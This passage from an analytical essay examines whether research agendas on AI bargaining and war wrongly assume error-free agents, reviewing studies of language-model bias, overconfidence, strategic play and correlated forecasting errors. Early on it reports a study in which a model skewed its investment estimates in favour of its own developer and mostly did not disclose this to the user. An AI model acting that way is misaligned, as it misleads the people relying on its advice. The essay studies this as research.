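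This work turns to how actual models behave, but most of it concerns their preferences rather than their misjudgements. Spite was already on Clifton's 2022 list of preferences that make conflict more likely, and a spiteful model can start a conflict even if it judges its opponent perfectly. *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, is the closest the persona work comes to studying biased judgement. When a user was thinking of investing in an AI company, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst if the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than if it was OpenAI. It mostly did not tell the user about this influence. A model whose estimates about a war were biased in the same way could mislead the government it was advising.

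The theory has changed too. A 2026 post listed on the same page argues that researchers should stop assuming AI bargainers will play an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to what the other actually does, and instead ask what beliefs they are likely to have about each other. Experiments on language models could help answer that question. However, the page still describes the 2020 agenda as "influential" on the Center's priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements.

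## Was it a mistake to rely on rationalist models?

The language models in Payne's games misjudged their opponents in both directions, yet the research agendas on AI conflict start from theories of agents that reason without error. Based on the psychology of war and tests of language models, one could object that the agendas began with the wrong causes of conflict. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether the errors fade as models improve, since the causes on Fearon's list will not fade.

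### What greater capability can't fix

Two systems that never made a mistake could still fight because each one's strength was hidden from the other or because power was about to shift between them. A more capable system might understand why a deal was failing and still be unable to save it, as B was in the ten-year dispute. By contrast, a system that discovers its own bias usually has reason to correct it, and so does the company that built it. Research on future AI systems can therefore sensibly concentrate on the problems most likely to remain once those systems are built.

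Clifton points to one such problem, incompatible commitments, that would remain even if both systems could prove and promise anything. If each has already bound itself to take 60 of the 100, they will fight even if each then proves its commitment to the other.

Goldstein assumes that both sides mostly act rationally and calls this a "worst-case scenario", because it shows that war could come even if both played their best strategy. If errors make war more likely on balance, this is closer to a best case, since rational parties are the least likely to fight. A danger that exists even for them is hard to dismiss, but a rationalist model would then understate the risk. Goldstein does allow for one error, predicting that many people will keep seeing AI systems as docile and will in effect put humanity's chance of winning at 1. In the running example, a side certain of victory would demand 90,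 and its opponent would concede at most 70.

Rationalist models also suggest more specific remedies than telling leaders that they are probably overconfident. Inspection deals with hidden strength, and outside enforcement or slower growth deals with a shift in power. But these remedies can do harm when they only partly work. Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could encourage threats and so increase the losses from conflict.

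### One remedy, two disputes

Suppose again that A and B dispute 100 and that war costs each of them 10. In the first dispute, B may have a secret weapon. A would win with probability 0.8 if B didn't have it and 0.4 if B did. A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B has it, so A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and expects 60 from war. B does have the weapon, so it expects 50 from war and won't let A have more than 50. Neither side has reasoned badly. If B then lets A inspect the weapon, A lowers its estimate to 0.4 and will accept anything above 30.

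In the second dispute, both sides know everything about each other's forces, and A's true chance of winning is 0.6. Each side asks its own AI system for a forecast. A's system puts A's chance at 0.75, and B's system puts it at 0.5. Weapons inspections would not change either forecast, because both systems already had the right figures.

| | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Room for a deal |
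|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weapon, before disclosure | 60 | 50 | none |
| Secret weapon, after disclosure | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Biased forecasts, before disclosure | 65 | 60 | none |
| Biased forecasts, after disclosure | 65 | 60 | none |
| Biased forecasts, after correction | 50 | 70 | 20 |

In the first dispute B gains by disclosing, since a settlement will bring it between 50 and 70 instead of the 50 it expects from war. Once strong states can prove their strength, states that stay silent look weak, so the next strongest have a reason to disclose too, and so on. Clifton notes that states may still not disclose, for instance if seeing B's weapon would show A how to defeat it. B might then reveal the weapon only if A first made a binding promise not to use what it learned.

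A record of each system's earlier forecasts might settle the second dispute. If A's system had overrated its own side by 15 percentage points on average, and B's system had overrated its own side by 10, both governments could correct for this and arrive at the same estimate, 0.6. A binding treaty wouldn't settle the dispute, because there are no terms that both sides would sign.

The agendas' defenders can reasonably reply to this example that a commitment can sometimes get around a false forecast without correcting it. DiGiovanni's simulated war works this way, though a side would have a reason to refuse to commit if it suspected the simulation would be less favourable than its own forecast.

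### Do biases shrink as models improve?

Larger models usually make fewer of the errors that psychologists test for. Letting a model reason longer before answering helps much less reliably.

Early results looked very encouraging. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave models 150 puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting price for the camera is 40 cents, but the right one is 20. People gave the tempting answer 55 per cent of the time, and a late version of GPT-3 did so 80 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 15 per cent for ChatGPT-3.5 and zero for ChatGPT-4. Writing out the steps explained only part of the improvement, since ChatGPT-4 gave the tempting answer just 10 per cent of the time even when told to reply as briefly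 as possible. But a rival's intentions can't be calculated the way the camera's price can.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that newer models tended to answer questions about beliefs more rationally but questions about preferences less rationally. On ten belief questions, such as how to revise an estimate in light of new evidence, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. On six preference questions, such as whether to gamble to avoid a loss, Claude 2 gave the typical irrational human answer to one and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible. A model that continued both trends would misperceive less but might take more risks when losing.

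More recent models don't seem to have continued the second trend. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven of them on six biases, using five management scenarios for each bias. All seven leaned away from loss aversion, as a player maximising its average winnings would. They also tended to back away from a course they had already committed to, whereas people tend to persist. Five scenarios are too few to establish either result.

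Only two of Kraishan's results were statistically reliable. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, as it does with people. An early casualty figure in a briefing might have this effect. The other was a framing effect, in which describing a choice in terms of gains or losses moved the models in the opposite direction from people. This is still a problem for a government, because advice that changes with the wording is unreliable.

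*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 language models on eight biases. The models gave biased answers between 18 and 57 per cent of the time. The rate fell with size up to about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then levelled off. Of the eight biases, the one that matters most for conflict spirals is the habit of explaining behaviour by character. Among the leading models of the time, GPT-4.1 showed it in 11 per cent of answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 46 per cent.

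Longer prompts reduced most of the biases but made this one worse. Averaged over all the models, the rate rose from 33 per cent with the barest prompts to 48 per cent with more detailed ones. The scenarios came from daily life, such as a job candidate who seems irritable in an interview, but the result may also matter for simulated crises, where the briefings are long and full of detail about the rival's character.

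Reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer, have shown little sign of being less biased overall. Kraishan compared such models with ordinary ones from the same four companies and found them slightly more biased, though the difference could be due to chance. In the cleanest comparison, a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was no less biased with thinking that averaged up to 620 tokens than with thinking switched off. Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of their size but showed no comparable gain on the other seven biases. Much longer reasoning might still help, since the models in Kraishan's test rarely produced more than a few thousand tokens of it.

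### Do better models know when they are wrong?

False optimism depends partly on confidence, and the results on confidence are mixed. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for figures such as the share of Americans who had ever smoked 100 cigarettes. Each model had to give a range that it was 95 per cent sure contained the true figure. The ranges contained it only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 43 per cent, against 10 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but more reasoning didn't consistently help.

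ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, report better results from multiple-choice questions. They used the same kind of score as Friedman did for his officials, on which zero is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Opus was, if anything, underconfident. Within each family, larger models scored better than smaller ones. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 to 0.117 when it reasoned more than the minimum, with no further gain at the highest setting. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, scored 0.367, which is worse than guessing at random and admitting it.

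Reasoning can also add false certainty. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence before and after working through logic problems. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.34 to 0.47, although reasoning often narrowed the gap on other kinds of problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in other models. Still, a government can't safely assume that a model's confidence is justified just because the model reasoned for longer.

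Developers can train models to judge themselves more accurately. The method in *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model's confidence both before and after it reasons, and makes that confidence more accurate with little loss of performance. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research by Xie and colleagues in which models that learned by imitating examples tended to have accurate confidence, while training by reward made models overconfident. If so, a technique that makes models more capable can also make them overconfident.

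Statistical correction is another option. Hobor and colleagues compared some of each model's ranges with the true answers, measured how far off they were and widened the rest to match. Most models' ranges then contained the true answer close to the promised 95 per cent of the time. But the method needs a set of similar questions with known answers, which a government does not have when it wants to know who would win a war over a particular island. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, also reports that biases developers have reduced in one context often re-emerge in another. The claim that biases can be trained away is therefore strongest for questions with known answers, which are rare in war.

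Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so some of the errors may already be smaller. But newer models don't necessarily judge as people do. Wu and Shi found that Claude models as recent as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 still saw less malice in a whistleblower than people did.

### Playing against someone else

A model with accurate beliefs may still play badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They used each model's internal activity to estimate its beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. These estimated beliefs were usually more accurate than what the models said when asked. Over repeated rounds, though, the estimated beliefs drifted away from correct updating, and the first and latest moves influenced them too much.

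The models also made poor use of their own readings. Choosing the best action given those readings would have improved their results in about 95 per cent of games. Putting the readings into the prompt didn't consistently help. So even a perfect exchange of information might not be enough, because a system could learn the truth about its rival and fail to act on it.

More capable language models behave more like the players in a rationalist model, which isn't always an advantage. In one guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who know that everyone else is rational all choose 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18, while people typically guess about 37. The best guess against such people is about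 25, so the models guessed too low, as if people were more rational than they are. An AI system could make the same mistake, with far worse results, if it assumed that a human government would see through a bluff or give way once its position was hopeless.

Teo's own experiments used six sizes of one older model family, Qwen 2.5. Size affected how many steps ahead the models reasoned, but none of them revised their beliefs about the other players over a repeated game. People who contribute to a shared fund typically give less over time as they see others holding back, whereas the models kept giving as much or more.

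### Would honest systems agree?

Disclosure settles the dispute over the secret weapon because both sides draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. AI systems with different training might draw different conclusions from it. Goldstein raises the same worry about AI systems and humans, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can expect an AI system to share a prior with every human it deals with on every task.

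Disclosure can widen the disagreement between two honest systems that start with different priors. Suppose one system thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is aggressive, and another thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Both then see a verified document that an aggressive rival would be three times as likely as a peaceful one to produce. The first system moves to 25 per cent and the second to 75, so the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50. Enough evidence would eventually bring them together, and after four such documents in total they would be at 90 and 99 per cent, but a crisis may be over by then.

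The prospects are much better with a common prior. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents who share one and know each other's estimates can't go on disagreeing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that they needn't talk for long, because the number of messages they need depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, not on how complicated the subject is.

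Aaronson also questions whether people have different priors. If two people do, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their careers, their friends or their kindergarten teachers. At some earlier time they would have had the same prior, and each one's experiences since then count as evidence the other hasn't seen. The argument is rather optimistic when applied to people, who can't list everything that influenced them. It suits AI systems better, because developers have records of the training data. But companies guard those records closely, and a difference caused by post-training rewards isn't evidence about the world.

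For now, the objection that the two sides may start from different priors is probably stronger for disputes between people and AI systems than for disputes between two leading language models, because those models learned from much of the same text.

### Many copies, one error

A government that distrusted one forecast might average the forecasts of ten copies of the model, but that similarity could make the average little better than a single forecast. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that ten copies of a small open model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be wrong about the same questions.

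If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of r, the forecasters are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent ones. Ten copies of a model with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.37, independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the total can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.4, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.17 independent ones.

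Post-training is partly responsible. In a 70-billion-parameter model, training on preferred answers raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent. The model made fewer errors, and those that remained were more alike. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the effect. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend across many models, with more capable ones making more similar mistakes.

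In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the models' correlation comes from how Spiro measured it, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Still, a government would have learned little more from consulting all three models than from consulting one.

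Shared errors don't always make war more likely. If governments A and B rely on the same model and it overrates A's chances to both of them, B will settle for less than it should, but the error won't lead them to fight. A shared error is more dangerous if it favours whichever government is asking, or if it makes each side read the other's defensive steps as a threat.

Spiro's results may reflect an error of the first kind. All three models gave too high a probability to "yes", by 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Suppose A and B each ask the same model, "Will we win?" If the model adds 7 points to both answers, both governments will still accept any split that gives A between 57 and 63. If it adds 14 points, no split is acceptable to both. Friedman's officials made a similar error when they answered opposite questions. Spiro didn't ask the models opposite questions, so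 the models may simply have predicted too much change in the world. If the problem is how the question is asked, a government can correct for it by asking the model both whether A will win and whether B will win, then averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second.

### Can the biases wait?

The most forward-looking argument for relying on rationalist models is that future AI systems might no longer have their biases. But language models already advise people, and their errors could cause harm if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of such adoption among users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, users' forecasts later moved towards the answers the models would give, but no more than one would expect if both were approaching the truth.

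That is weak reassurance, because the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and it compared forecasts from just before ChatGPT's release with forecasts from about two months after it. Metaculus users are also far more accurate than the models were, so they had little reason to defer to the models. An official with an hour to assess an unfamiliar crisis may have much more reason to do so.

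Clifton points out that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect one another or make binding promises. These systems would also be the most similar to today's models and the least likely to have outgrown their errors. An agenda that postpones the study of misjudgement is therefore harder to justify, because it omits misjudgement from its analysis of a period that Clifton already considers dangerous.

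This doesn't mean the agendas should have started with psychology. In 2020 there were no simulated crises between language models to learn from, and a list of human biases would have been a poor guide, because Kraishan's models reversed several of them. Without a rationalist standard, we also couldn't tell whether GPT-5.2's strike on the last turn of a lost game was a mistake or a reasonable gamble. But it would be a mistake now to assume that disclosure and commitment are enough.

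Adding a check for biased forecasts to the agendas' proposals would take little extra work. Before two AI systems opened their files to each other, a third party could give both of them several hundred questions about military and political events, with answers that only it knew. Each side would then see how far off both systems' forecasts usually were, and in which direction. If the systems still disagreed after seeing the same files, both sides could use the scores to get some idea of whose forecast to doubt. The check would be least reliable for a war unlike anything in the questions.
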